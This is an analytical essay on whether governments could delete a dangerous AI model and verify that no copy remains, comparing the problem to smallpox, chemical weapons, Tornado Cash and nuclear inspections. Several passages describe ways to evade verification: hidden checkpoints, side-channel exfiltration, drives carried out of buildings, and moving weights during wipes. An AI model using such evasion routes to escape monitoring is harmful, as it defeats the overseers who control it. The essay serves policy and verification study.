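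The software kept running throughout, but most people stopped using it. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that transactions on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that the money coming in fell by 68% in 30 days. This drop can be smaller because a few large users may keep sending money after many small ones have left.

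The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked largely by frightening people who helped others use the software. Most users withdraw their money through a relayer, a middleman who submits the transaction for a fee. Three of the largest relayers stopped within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never came back, according to Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*.

In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found a lasting fall in transactions and in the diversity of users. But for most of the pools, net inflows (deposits minus withdrawals) recovered to above their earlier level while the sanctions were still in force.

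The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court had ruled that software without an owner was not property that the government could block. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end that June, saw almost no recovery, but Bitquery found that deposits on Ethereum rose by 69% in April. Bitquery sells blockchain data and benefits from striking findings, but its figures run to August 2026 and leave little doubt that use returned. Deposits in the latest year were 6% above the old record, although many were very small. There were a third fewer users than before the sanctions, and the 100 largest supplied 42% of the money, up from 24%.

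Services with a central operator fared differently depending on where they were. Hydra, a Russian-language drug market, stopped receiving cryptocurrency after German police seized its servers, according to FXStreet's *Sanctions couldn't pull the plug on Tornado Cash* (2023). But American sanctions had little effect on Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange whose operators and users were mostly in Russia. The Russian government did not enforce the sanctions, and Blockworks reports that users had almost no reason to leave.

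A ban on an open-weight model might well have a similar early effect, because companies would stop offering it and law-abiding users would switch to something else. But Tornado Cash gets worse as people leave, because an observer can more easily guess whose money is whose when the pool holds few deposits. An AI model works equally well however many people use it.

### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign that ended smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. Nearly every country took part, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Her death made the remaining laboratory samples look much more dangerous.

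In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories reported that they held the smallpox virus. The WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to an approved laboratory, and by 1984 the only known stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to a laboratory in Siberia. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member countries vote, has repeatedly put off destroying these two stocks, partly because some scientists want to use them to test drugs and vaccines.

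The WHO mostly had to rely on each country's own account of which smallpox stocks it had destroyed. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, later said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tons of the virus as a weapon. It had also donated hundreds of millions of vaccine doses to the eradication campaign. A government can sincerely want to end a danger to its own people and still want to keep the means of threatening others. Some governments would probably treat a dangerous AI model the same way.

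For 30 years American officials told the world, mistakenly but in good faith, that the country's only stock of smallpox virus was in Atlanta. Then, in July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of the virus in a cardboard box. The vials dated from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. WHO observers watched the vials being destroyed in February 2015.

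Even finding and destroying every sample of smallpox, including the vials in Atlanta and Siberia, would no longer be enough to rule out its return. In 2016 the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, made live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, without a sample of it. They ordered pieces of its DNA by mail from a commercial supplier and put them together. The project cost about $100,000 and took about six months. Scientists published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s, so a skilled team could probably make that virus too, although WHO rules forbid it.

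The virus's published genetic sequence is also a kind of copy. It is about 186,000 letters long, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, and nobody has seriously proposed trying to delete it from the world's computers. Making the virus from its sequence requires a well-equipped laboratory and unusual skill. Running an AI model from a file of its weights is easier, since an experienced engineer with suitable chips could do it in perhaps an afternoon.

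Smallpox was also an unusually good candidate for eradication. It infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to find, and a vaccine could stop each outbreak. Without new people to infect, the virus died out everywhere except in laboratory freezers. But a copy of an AI model can survive without being used, and no equivalent of a vaccine would make it harmless.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans all chemical weapons. Eight members declared a total of about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, most of it in Russia and the United States. Under the treaty, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the stockpiles against the declarations and monitored their destruction. On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of the declared chemical weapons, an American rocket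 filled with nerve agent, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

The word "declared" matters because of what happened in Syria. In August 2013, during the country's civil war, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government's forces. Russia and the United States then negotiated a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of the country, an American ship neutralized the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

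Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and the government changed its account many times over the following decade. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let the inspectors back in. The head of the OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the program.

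Something similar had happened in Libya, which declared its weapons in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported shells filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi had not declared. Inspectors had worked in both countries for years, but they learned much more once the people hiding things lost power. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, yet Britain concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

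Model weights would be harder to find than chemical weapons. A large chemical arsenal fills warehouses and has to be made in factories, which leave traces in the soil and in purchase records. Inspectors who destroy 99% of a country's chemical shells also leave it able to kill far fewer people, whereas destroying 99 of 100 copies of a model leaves the last holder with everything the model can do.

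### How AI weights compare

| | Cost of another copy | Ease of hiding | Needed to use it | Harm from one survivor | Incentive to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet and Conficker | Almost nothing | Easy in storage, harder once it contacts other machines | Vulnerable computers, and a way to send them orders | Can start a new outbreak | Strong for criminals, none for the infected |
| DeCSS and The Pirate Bay | Almost nothing | Very easy | A home computer | Small | Strong for fans and protesters |
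| Tornado Cash | Almost nothing | Runs in the open | An internet connection and a crowd of other users | Depends on the number of users | Strong for people with money to hide |
| Smallpox virus | Low for a skilled laboratory | Easy in a freezer | People without immunity | Possibly a pandemic | Weak, apart from research and weapons |
| Chemical weapons | High | Hard in bulk, easy in small amounts | A way to deliver them | Deaths in one area | Strong for a few governments |
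| AI weights | Almost nothing | Easy in storage, harder when running | AI chips and electricity | Everything the model can do | Strong for businesses, criminals and governments |

An AI model's weights are as easy to copy as DeCSS, the DVD decryption program, and about as easy to hide as a vial of smallpox in a freezer. A single surviving copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could do far more harm than a surviving copy of DeCSS. Governments gave up smallpox and most chemical weapons partly because they had little use for them, but many people would have a reason to keep a copy of a dangerous model, since a leading AI model can write software, do research and make money for its owner every day.

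A government's main advantage is that AI systems need chips, which are scarcer than anything DeCSS or Conficker needed. This advantage is weaker against small models, which can run on a single older chip.

### Reducing use when copies remain

A government might reasonably care more about preventing harm than about erasing the last copy. The smallpox virus still exists in two laboratories, and forgotten samples may exist elsewhere, but there has been no known case since 1978. Conficker still infects old machines, but its author never used the botnet for anything worse than selling fake antivirus software, although security experts had feared attacks on the internet itself. The Emotet takedown didn't last, but it gave victims ten months of relief.

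On this view, opponents of a ban overstate how much the surviving copies matter. Most people do not go to much trouble to use a banned product when a legal one is nearly as good. If a model's main harm is that it helps thousands of mediocre criminals commit fraud, removing it from popular download sites and cloud services could prevent most of that harm. Someone with a copy at home would still have to find the chips to run it and keep it working without support. Defenders would also have more time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

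This argument is strong when harm rises roughly in line with the number of users. It is much weaker when a few people could cause most of the harm, because they are the least likely to obey a ban. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people use a model, and ten of them want to build a weapon with it. After a ban, 90% of the ordinary users stop, but only half of the dangerous ones do. The total would fall by about 90%, to 1,004, but five would-be weapon makers would remain, so an agency that counted downloads would greatly overestimate the ban's success.

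The Tornado Cash figures partly fit this pattern. The users who left were mostly small, and the largest now account for a greater share of the money, though a large user is not necessarily a criminal. Use also rose within weeks of the Treasury lifting the sanctions, because the software had remained available throughout. A state that relies on suppression has to sustain it for as long as copies exist, including under later governments that may have other priorities.

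## Can anyone prove that no copy remains?

A state can prove to a rival that a particular computer no longer holds a dangerous model, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy exists anywhere. A company that says it "deleted the model" could mean either claim, and an inspector can confirm that the company's machines no longer hold the model without learning whether an employee has a copy at home. Verifying that a model has forgotten one person's data is a different problem because, as *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes, the auditor still has a model to examine.

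### Showing that one computer is empty

An inspector who lists a computer's files sees only what the owner's software reports, and the owner may have changed that software to hide some of them. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by filling the memory instead of searching it. If a machine can store 100 GB, and the inspector can confirm that it now holds 100 GB of new random data, it has no room for anything else.

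Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the first version that needs no special hardware in 2010, as a way to clear malicious software from small devices such as sensors. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) explain how it works in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then return a short code that depends on all the data. The key for calculating the code is in the last part to arrive, so the device has to store everything before it can start the calculation.

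Sending that much data to a large machine takes a long time. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) describe a version in which the device produces the data itself:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, called a seed.
2. The device uses the seed to calculate a value for each location in its memory and writes the value there, over whatever the location held before. Each value depends on several others, so the device can't calculate one without first calculating many more.
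3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and times each answer.
4. The device passes if every answer is correct and arrives before a deadline.

A device that kept the old model would have to leave some locations unfilled. If the verifier asked for the value at one of them, the device would have to compute it and would miss the deadline. It might also get the value from another computer. Earlier methods prevented this by cutting off all the device's communications, for example with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues also use the deadline to prevent this, because an answer from a distant computer would arrive too late.

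The number of questions determines how much a cheater could hide. If a device keeps a tenth of its memory for old data, each question has a 10% chance of exposing it, so its chance of passing 71 questions is about 0.06% (0.9^71). That is good enough for a sensor, but a tenth of the 15 TB of disk space in one tray of a modern AI server rack is 1.5 TB, which is almost enough to hold Kimi K3. To have a 99% chance of catching a 1.56 TB model hidden in a rack with 500 TB of storage, a verifier would need to ask about 1,500 questions. At a thousandth of a second each, the questions would take less than two seconds.

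Filling the memory takes far longer. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods, but only on three tiny processors with less than half a megabyte of memory each. Engineers at Amodo Design have since tried the approach on AI hardware, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. From tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, they estimated that filling the working memory of a newer GB200 tray would take 43 minutes. A cheating processor would need at least 65,536 steps to recalculate a missing value, but could carry out only about 40,900 before their deadline of a thousandth of a second. Disks took much longer to fill. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged about 160 MB per second and took more than an hour and a half. At that rate, filling a tray's 15 TB of disk space could take over 24 hours.

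The engineers expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, because the machine needs some software to run the test. That is far too little space for the weights of a leading model.

Nvidia's chips can also clear their own memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the company's driver sends cryptographically signed commands to a security engine on the chip, which overwrites the data. This suits a customer who trusts Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector in an American data center would probably prefer a test that does not depend on an American company's honesty.

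Bursuc and colleagues point out that a forensic laboratory might still recover data from a device even after a proof of secure erasure. Flash drives are especially difficult because they contain spare memory cells that ordinary software can't reach. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block of the drive, which is too slow and expensive to be practical. Shredding the drives in front of the inspectors is easier if nobody needs them again.

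### Why empty computers are not enough

The Amodo engineers found that inspectors would have to wipe all the storage in a system at the same time. If they wiped one disk at a time, the owner could move the model to a clean disk before they reached the next. The owner could do the same between two buildings or two countries. To rule this out, inspectors would have to wipe every storage device in the world at once, including phones, old laptops and drives in drawers. Since nobody can do this, inspectors test the machines they know about, and the list of those machines usually comes from the owner.

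A test result also holds only for the moment of the test. Someone who copied the model the day before can put it back on the same machine an hour after the inspectors leave.

### Quantum certified deletion

Cryptographers have found a way to prove that someone has given up the only copy of a message, but it requires an encrypted message that can't be copied, and model weights can be copied. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains the idea using the example of a locked safe. Someone who has never had the key can prove that they have given up the contents by returning the safe. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the person could have kept a copy.

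Quantum states cannot, in general, be copied, and measuring them usually changes them. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender, Alice, encodes information in a series of quantum particles, each of which can be measured in one of two ways. Measuring a particle the wrong way destroys its information. Some particles hold information needed to decrypt the message, and the others serve as a check. Bob, the receiver, does not know which are which.

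Bob deletes the message by measuring every particle in the way that suits the check particles. He sends the results to Alice, who knows what the check particles should show. If his results match, he must have measured almost all the particles that way and destroyed the information needed to decrypt the message. He could not read it even if Alice later published the key.

The proof works only if Bob deletes the message before he gets the key. With both the key and the particles, he could read the message and still send Alice a valid proof. This rules out the method for any model that has been used, because a computer can run a model only if its weights are ordinary, readable data, which anyone with access can copy.

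The scheme might one day protect a backup that nobody had ever opened, but the size of the weights would be a problem. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs a new key at least as long as each message. Encrypting Kimi K3 would take a key of more than 12 trillion bits and at least as many quantum particles. The paper proposes a more practical way to handle keys, but that method also relies on the fact that quantum states can't be copied.

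### Barnett's argument

Barnett argues that once other states know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even if this is true. Ordinary training involves many running copies and checkpoints, so there are many opportunities to take one. Even tamper-proof training logs might not rule out theft, because a log of file transfers would miss someone who worked out the weights by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions while it ran.

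Computer security normally protects an owner's secrets from outsiders, but here the developer itself may want to smuggle out a copy of its model, and it employs the guards and knows the building. Even constant surveillance would not detect a copy taken before it began.

The point about power and radio measurements is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers have recovered the weights of small networks from such measurements, but nobody is known to have done it with a leading model, and extracting trillions of weights would be much harder. A dishonest developer would probably find it easier to save an extra checkpoint and leave it out of the records.

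Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. Barnett uses the argument to support preventing anyone from training dangerous models, but someone who disagreed with that goal could still accept the argument. It is strongest for existing models, because no outside inspector watched their developers train them. Inspectors could at least observe a future model's training from the start.

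### Custody from the start of training

Cankaya, also of MIRI, proposes a way to do this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The developer would give an independent body a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint, which would identify it without revealing the weights. Devices on the data center's network cables would record fingerprints of everything that went in or out. The inspectors could later pick some of these fingerprints at random and require the developer to produce the matching data inside a sealed room. Computers there would repeat the declared work and check that it produced the same traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes the recording devices in more detail.

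This would probably catch anyone who sent a whole model over the monitored cables. Suppose the records divide traffic into 1 GB pieces and the inspectors check 1% of them. A 1.56 TB model would take up 1,560 pieces, so the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^1,560, or about one in six million.

A developer might try to send data without using the cables, for example by sending radio signals or varying the building's power use. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending Kimi K3 would take almost 400 years. Even if the model were compressed to a tenth of its size, sending it would take about 40 years.

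Carrying the model out on a drive would be far quicker. Cankaya's design therefore requires constantly monitoring everyone who enters or leaves and which machines they touch. Tamper-evident seals can show that somebody has opened a machine, but Cankaya does not expect them to stop a capable government on their own. Chips are even harder to check. Researchers have put a hidden flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own chips and compare the results.

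Custody would also change how AI companies work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest monitoring every copy of a model by preventing its weights from leaving a closely watched data center. Under that rule, Cursor's developers could not have trained Composer 2 across two continents, and Google could not put Gemini on customers' own machines. A company might accept such limits for a model it already suspected was dangerous, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

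Some methods of checking how a model was trained would create more copies of it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers prove mathematically that they trained a model as declared, without revealing the model. To answer an inspector's questions, the developer would save the weights after every training step. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy would take up about 810 GB, so copies from 100 steps would take up 81 TB. The developer would keep only the most recent copies, but those would eventually have to be deleted too, and someone would have to verify that all the copies were gone. They estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months.

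### Destroying the key instead of the weights

Encryption can disable copies even when nobody knows where they are. If the weights exist only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy useless, including any that a thief has already taken abroad. Part of the technology exists. *MGX* (2020) describes an AI chip that keeps a model encrypted in memory outside the chip and decrypts the weights only inside it, using keys that the chip generates itself.

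The inspectors would then have to establish that nobody had kept the key, which is much easier to hide than the weights. A typical key is 256 bits long and fits on a slip of paper. It could leave the building in about a quarter of a second through a hidden channel that carries 1,000 bits per second. The last gigabyte that the Amodo engineers could not wipe could hold more than 30 million such keys.

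Dividing the decryption key among several parties would help. If decrypting the weights requires every piece, any one party can make the other pieces useless by destroying all copies of its own. Two rival governments could each hold a piece, and neither would have to trust the other to destroy its own. But a chip must have the whole key, or some other means of decrypting the weights, while running the model. Both governments would have to believe that the chip's maker had left no hidden way to read the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists tamper-resistant memory for AI chips as a subject for research.

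The protection also has to be in place from the start. If the weights were ever unencrypted where an engineer could reach them, even briefly for debugging, destroying the key later would not affect a copy made then.

### People who would know

An employee might reveal a copy that no instrument could detect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend interviewing staff and creating programs that protect and reward whistleblowers. These measures could start soon, unlike most of the technical methods. But Baker and colleagues warn that the measures' effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

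Whistleblowers are more useful against secret training than against secret copies, because training a leading model takes a large team, while one person can copy the finished weights and never tell anyone. If each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 64% when 20 people know and about 10% when only two do. An employee who made a copy out of curiosity and then forgot about it would not report it.

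### What the verification surveys cover

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, are fairly optimistic in their surveys about checking international agreements on AI, but they mostly consider agreements about how people use chips. Scher and Thiergart examine how states could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and make sure a safety test uses the right model. Baker and colleagues add ways to check that a declared model was trained as its developer claims, and that nobody is secretly using large numbers of chips. They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking, three technical and three based on people, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until there is much more research.

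Chips are a natural thing to monitor. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by advisers to the United Nations, explains that large-scale computing can be detected, measured and restricted, while data and algorithms are easily copied and shared. But model weights are data, and monitoring chips would not reveal a dormant copy because it uses none.

Even a running copy may use too few chips for these methods to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their survey to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, but about 20 H100s are enough to run Kimi K3. A state could therefore pass every check in the survey while storing one copy and running another. Monitoring smaller groups of chips could make the stored copy less useful, but it would not prove that the copy was gone.

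### What a clean inspection is worth

Without proof, governments have to judge how likely it is that a copy remains. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has hidden one, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. The government then learns that the inspectors have found nothing.

Imagine 1,000 rivals in the same position. One hundred have a hidden copy, and the inspectors find 60 of these. The other 40 pass the inspection, along with the 900 honest ones. Among the 940 that pass, 40 are hiding a copy, so the chance has fallen from 10% to 4.3%. In general, if p is the chance before the inspection and d is the chance that the inspectors would find a copy, the chance after a clean inspection is:

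p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

After three clean inspections, each with an independent 60% chance of finding a copy, only 6.4 of the 100 cheaters would remain undetected, and the chance would be 0.7%. The result depends heavily on how suspicious the government was to begin with:

| Chance of a hidden copy at the start | After one clean inspection | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
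| 50% | 28.6% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Repeated inspections are often not independent. Suppose that 60% of cheaters would hide the copy in a declared data center, where inspectors would always find it, and 40% would put it in a military base or a private home, where inspectors never go. The first clean inspection still lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 10% to 4.3%. Later inspections of the same data centers do not lower it further, because the first would have caught everyone who hid a copy there. To learn more, the inspectors would have to search somewhere else or use another kind of evidence, such as interviews.

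A 60% chance of finding a copy is also optimistic, because a copy can fit on a portable drive. If an expensive inspection had a 5% chance of finding one, a clean result would lower the probability that a copy exists only from 10% to about 9.5%.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa is the best example of a state that gave up a secret weapon and persuaded others that it had done so. It built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, dismantled them in secret, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work that November. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, former inspectors distinguish between checking that South Africa's declaration was correct and checking that it was complete. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by counting the items it lists, but they have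 to search for unlisted items to check that it is complete.

President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal South Africa's nuclear weapons program until March 1993. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team. South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the program, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The country had destroyed many of the program's records, which made the inspectors' work harder, but South African History Online reports that officials gave them thousands of pages of other documents. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the weapons and said it had no indication that sensitive parts of the program remained. Finding no such indication is weaker than proving that nothing was left. Work to check whether South Africa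 had declared all its low-enriched uranium also continued after the agency's 1993 report, according to Heinonen (2014) in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

The inspectors had a great advantage because uranium can't be copied. They could compare the amount that entered the enrichment plants with the amount that left as product and waste, and a missing bomb's worth would have left a gap in the figures. South Africa also said it had destroyed all the program's drawings and computer software, according to *South Africa* (2023). The inspectors had no comparable way to check this, but drawings are of limited use to anyone without enriched uranium. An AI model's weights are as easy to copy as the drawings, and the chips needed to run them are on sale.

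Iraq had much less success, although it no longer had the stockpiles other governments feared. It had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors to watch, and then hidden its biological weapons program until 1995. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, few governments were inclined to believe its account.

The inspectors got into every site they asked to see, but their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that "it is not enough to open doors", according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). Blix wanted evidence of what had happened to the old weapons, and Iraq had trouble providing it. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. Excavations accounted for 128 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments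 in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The other 29 might have been in pieces in the same ground, or in a warehouse. Even for the bombs they could account for, the inspectors could not verify how much biological agent Iraq had made or destroyed, according to USINFO (2003).

Witnesses did not settle the matter either. According to the UN's notes of Blix's June 2003 briefing, the inspectors had time to interview only a handful of the many people who had reportedly taken part in the destruction. Blix added that people living under a totalitarian government could not speak freely, which made all the interviews less credible.

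The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) reported that the inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programs, but added that this did not necessarily mean such weapons could not exist. After a much larger search, American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. Even then, the accounts were incomplete, and over the following years American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, many corroded, that Iraq had made before 1991.

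An honest state that had erased a dangerous AI model could easily be in Iraq's position. It could show empty computers and clean logs, but so could a state that had first put a copy on a drive in a safe. If both states would produce the same evidence, other governments couldn't use it to tell them apart, however much of it there was. A government that was already suspicious would stay suspicious, and the honest state could do little about it.

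An honest state could produce some evidence more easily than a dishonest one, but it would have to plan for this before deleting anything. It could keep the training logs and storage records, invite inspectors to watch the deletion, and let them interview engineers outside the country, with their families safe from retaliation. A company that erased its logs along with the weights, perhaps because they might help someone rebuild the model, would destroy much of the evidence that it had kept its word. South Africa had this problem with its nuclear records, but inspectors there could measure uranium instead.

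## Could a deleted system be built again?

Even if a government erased every copy of a dangerous model, the people who trained it would still know how to do so. With the same code and data, they could train another, much as scientists made horsepox virus without a sample of it. The new model's weights would differ because training involves chance, but its abilities would probably be much the same. A rival might also develop a model with those abilities independently.

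### What survives the weights

A developer that has destroyed a model's weights still has its training code, its data and its notes on which settings worked. A government could order it to destroy these as well. But much of the data comes from the public internet, researchers publish many of the methods, and the staff can take jobs elsewhere.

The deleted model's answers may survive too, and a developer could use them to train a replacement. This is called distillation, and the model that produced the answers is called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computing. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and someone with only saved answers could not get new ones from the deleted model. But a large enough collection would still be a good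 start on a replacement.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, distillation is widely believed to explain much of the progress of Chinese AI companies, though several of them deny it. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, this explanation overlooks the trade in training materials. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new datasets and practice tasks, and the companies behind them buy the same materials later at a steep discount. The sellers would still have these materials after an AI system was deleted.

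### The falling cost of training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run costs C today and the factor is r, the same ability costs C/rᵗ after t years. For a run that cost $100 million:

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After four years |
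|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $8 |

The $8 figure is absurdly low, which is a good reason not to project the highest rate very far. But many people could pay $28,000, and even at the lowest rate, a small company could afford to rebuild the model after four years.

The calculation assumes that chip prices stay constant. Computing has generally become cheaper over time, which would lower the cost further, although a shortage or export controls could raise it. The calculation also assumes that research continues at the same pace and that whoever rebuilds the model learns of the results. The $100 million covers only the computing for the final training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments are extra, and those costs may not fall as fast.

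Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A rebuilt model might therefore need far fewer chips than the deleted one, and so be harder to notice.

If training takes less computing, a rebuilt model could also fall outside the law's scope. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations both depend on how much computing the developer used. A model just above either threshold could have an equally capable successor below it within months, unless officials kept lowering the threshold.

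### Why the estimates differ so much

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 test results from between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

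The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the later improvement came from what developers do after pre-training, such as training models to reason through a problem before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's measure of pre-training quality barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

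*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) included this later training and looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. Averaging the lines, with more weight on the levels Scher thought most informative, gave 60× per year, while the median was 16×. The 60× figure is the highest estimate, but Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

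Such trend lines are often based on a few models, partly because companies seldom disclose how much computing they used. If one model needs a fifth of the computing of another released a month earlier, treating that as a steady trend implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against exactly this result. Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

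Some improvements mainly help large training runs, which is a further problem for anyone hoping to rebuild a model cheaply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times for training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times for runs of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, though a run of that size is far larger than any in the experiments.

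*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with an invented example in which one technique might cut the computation needed by a factor of four in a run of 10^25 operations, but by only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. As the run needed to match a deleted model shrank, each new technique of this kind would save less, and the cost might stop falling while still well above $28,000.

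Epoch AI's best guess is that the cost falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. That seems reasonable given the poor evidence. At that rate, the cost of rebuilding a $100 million model would fall to $1 million in two years. It would take a little over four years at the lowest rate Barnett cites and about 13 months at the highest. The range matters to a government planning a deletion because the faster the cost falls, the sooner more people could afford to rebuild the model.

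### How far behind the rivals are

Most people who want a model as capable as the deleted one will never have to train it, because somebody will publish one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on an index that combines many tests, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

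Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter chip controls and better defenses against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

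If these patterns hold, a model with the same general ability as a newly released closed model would be available for public download within two to ten months, even if the closed model were deleted. Mutual legal assistance often takes longer than that, so anyone might be able to download an equally capable model by the time foreign police reached a remaining copy of the deleted one.

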